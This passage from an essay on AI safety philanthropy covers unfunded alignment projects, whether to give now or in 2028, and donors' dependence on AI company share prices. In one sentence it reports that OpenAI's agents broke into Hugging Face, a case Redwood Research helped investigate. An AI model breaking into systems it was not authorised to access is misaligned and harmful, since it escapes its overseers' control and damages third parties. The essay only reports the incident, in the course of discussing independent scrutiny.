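Large pledges often take decades to turn into grants. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. If the founders gave away 5% of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to alignment, the field would get $560 million a year. That might double its philanthropic funding, but it is a small part of the $40 billion in the headlines.

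### Whether the field is still neglected

For a donor, a field is neglected if good projects go without money. The 41 projects that the Alignment Project shortlisted but didn't fund in its first round are better evidence of this than its overall rejection rate of more than 90%, because many of the rejected applications were probably weak or irrelevant. Funding all 41 at the average award of £450,000 would have cost about £18 million ($25 million), which is 7% of what Coefficient committed in August. If most of those projects still have no money, then either funders think they aren't worth funding or nobody has had time to look at them.

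Coefficient's account supports both explanations. It expects to keep rejecting many good proposals so that its staff can concentrate on the most important ones, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. The largest organisations with proven teams are probably no longer short of money. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had raised enough to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30.

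Small grants may be harder to get. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has typically made 100 to 200 grants a year of $5,000 to $200,000, is changing its leadership and warns of delays. It has the equivalent of about one full-time employee. A new researcher who needs $60,000 for a year's work may therefore struggle to raise it in the same month that an established group gets $70 million. Manifund and BlueDot Impact offer quick grants that fill part of the gap, and a donor with time to read applications could fill more of it.

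Work that the main funder dislikes may also be neglected. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors have been in the field for years, and few new ones have joined them. When one organisation supplies most of the money, its mistakes affect the whole field. For example, Coefficient was disappointed with technical research before 2025 and funded it cautiously, and no other philanthropic funder was large enough to make up the difference.

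As more money arrives, funders will probably accept projects that they would once have rejected. This has already happened in global health, where Coefficient used to require each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that Coefficient halved that requirement this year. Coefficient hasn't published a similar figure for alignment, where nobody can measure results in years of healthy life. Other donors would learn much more about how neglected alignment is from a list of the best projects Coefficient rejected, with reasons, than from its spending totals.

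### A grant now or a grant in 2028

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) presents a scenario of how the new wealth might reach the field. In the central case, money for AI safety grows from $220 million in 2025 to $410 million in 2027, then rises to $6.84 billion in 2028 as founders and the OpenAI Foundation turn shares into cash. The field can use only $920 million of that in 2028, and its capacity doesn't catch up with the available money until 2033. In the meantime, about $20 billion accumulates unspent.

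PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and parts of it already look wrong. Coefficient alone expects to commit more in 2026 than the whole field could use well in 2028 under the scenario. Coefficient uses a broader definition and some of its money will last for years, but the field may still be growing faster than in the scenario. The scenario also assumes that Anthropic's founders will give AI safety $3.68 billion a year, more than 3% of their entire pledge, although they have not promised the field any money.

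The expected jump still matters to a donor deciding when to give. On Cook and Corlouer's curve of diminishing returns, the value of an extra dollar in 2028 depends on how much the field is then spending:

| Field's spending in 2028, compared with 2026 | Research from an extra dollar in 2028, compared with 2026 | Yearly investment growth needed to make up for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 0% |
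| Twice as much | 62% | 27% |
| Four times as much | 38% | 62% |
| Ten times as much | 20% | 124% |

If a donor thinks spending is equally likely to quadruple or stay the same by 2028, an extra dollar then is worth 69% of one now. Savings would have to grow by about 20% a year to make up the difference, even without counting the chance that advanced AI arrives before then. Waiting is even worse in PierreChuzeville's scenario, because a dollar saved until 2028 would add to a backlog of money that nobody can use.

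Donors lose less by waiting if they plan to fund work that the new donors won't. If Anthropic's founders give mostly to global health, and the OpenAI Foundation mostly to medicine and cybersecurity, slow theoretical work on alignment could be as short of money in 2028 as it is today.

The new money also raises the value of grants that help the field grow. In the scenario, a grant that increased the field's capacity by 1% would let it use an extra $9 million of other people's money in 2028, and at least as much in each of the next four years. If training research managers now could achieve that for $10 million, the field could use at least $45 million more in donations, over four times the cost of the grant. Coefficient Giving makes the same argument without numbers when it says that money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years. The argument fails if the donations never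 come, because there would be no money to hire researchers for the new managers to supervise.

### Dependence on AI companies' share prices

Redwood Research, which gets much of its funding from Coefficient, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) points out that if the next wave of such funding comes from Anthropic and OpenAI shares, independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on how much investors think those companies are worth.

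Funding could fall when it is most needed. Suppose four donors fund an evaluator equally, and three of them hold their wealth in AI shares. If those shares halve and the three donors halve their grants, the evaluator loses 37.5% of its income. That loss would matter much more if the shares fell because a model had caused a serious accident than if they fell because AI progress had stalled, which would leave less to evaluate. The dip in Anthropic's shares on the day of Mills' report suggests that bad news about safety can reduce the money available to investigate it.

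The other danger is that donors avoid funding work that could lower the share price. If a founder holds $10 billion in shares, a critical report that lowers the price by 1% costs them $100 million, nearly three times the $36 million grant Redwood received in November 2025. If the founder has pledged to give away 80% of the shares, their personal loss falls to $20 million, but charities lose the other $80 million. Even a generous founder could therefore persuade themselves that the report isn't worth the money malaria prevention would lose.

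Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna told Forbes India. They can no longer profit personally from the stake, though the vehicle will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. A better reply to concerns about a conflict is that the stake was small beside the rest of their wealth. It was worth about $500 million in November 2025, when they had roughly $21 billion left to give. The stake has presumably grown a lot since, but the money behind Coefficient's existing grants came mainly from Facebook.

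Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that it has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than the companies do. He also argued that philanthropy can move faster than governments and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. These arguments for independent funders are good, but they will be harder to rely on if Anthropic's founders and staff become Coefficient's largest donors.

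Some arrangements limit a company's influence without refusing its money. OpenAI says its grant to the Alignment Project did not affect which proposals won, because the UK AI Security Institute ran the selection and OpenAI's money only let it fund more of them. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023, also pools contributions and has raised over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Pooling makes it harder for one company to punish a critic, but it helps less when the critic faults all the contributing companies or when a company can decline to contribute to the next round.

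The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest. It controls the company whose models its grantees might criticise, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the foundation's AI resilience team. The foundation could let an outside panel with no OpenAI shares control its model-safety budget, and commit the money for several years at a time.

Donors who hold AI shares could also sell some before they promise grants. An evaluator that already holds three years' budget can publish its findings regardless of how they affect the share price. Coefficient's three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI gives that group some of this security. Founders may be reluctant to sell because they would lose votes in the company, so evaluators should ask whether a pledge is in dollars or shares before they hire staff based on it.
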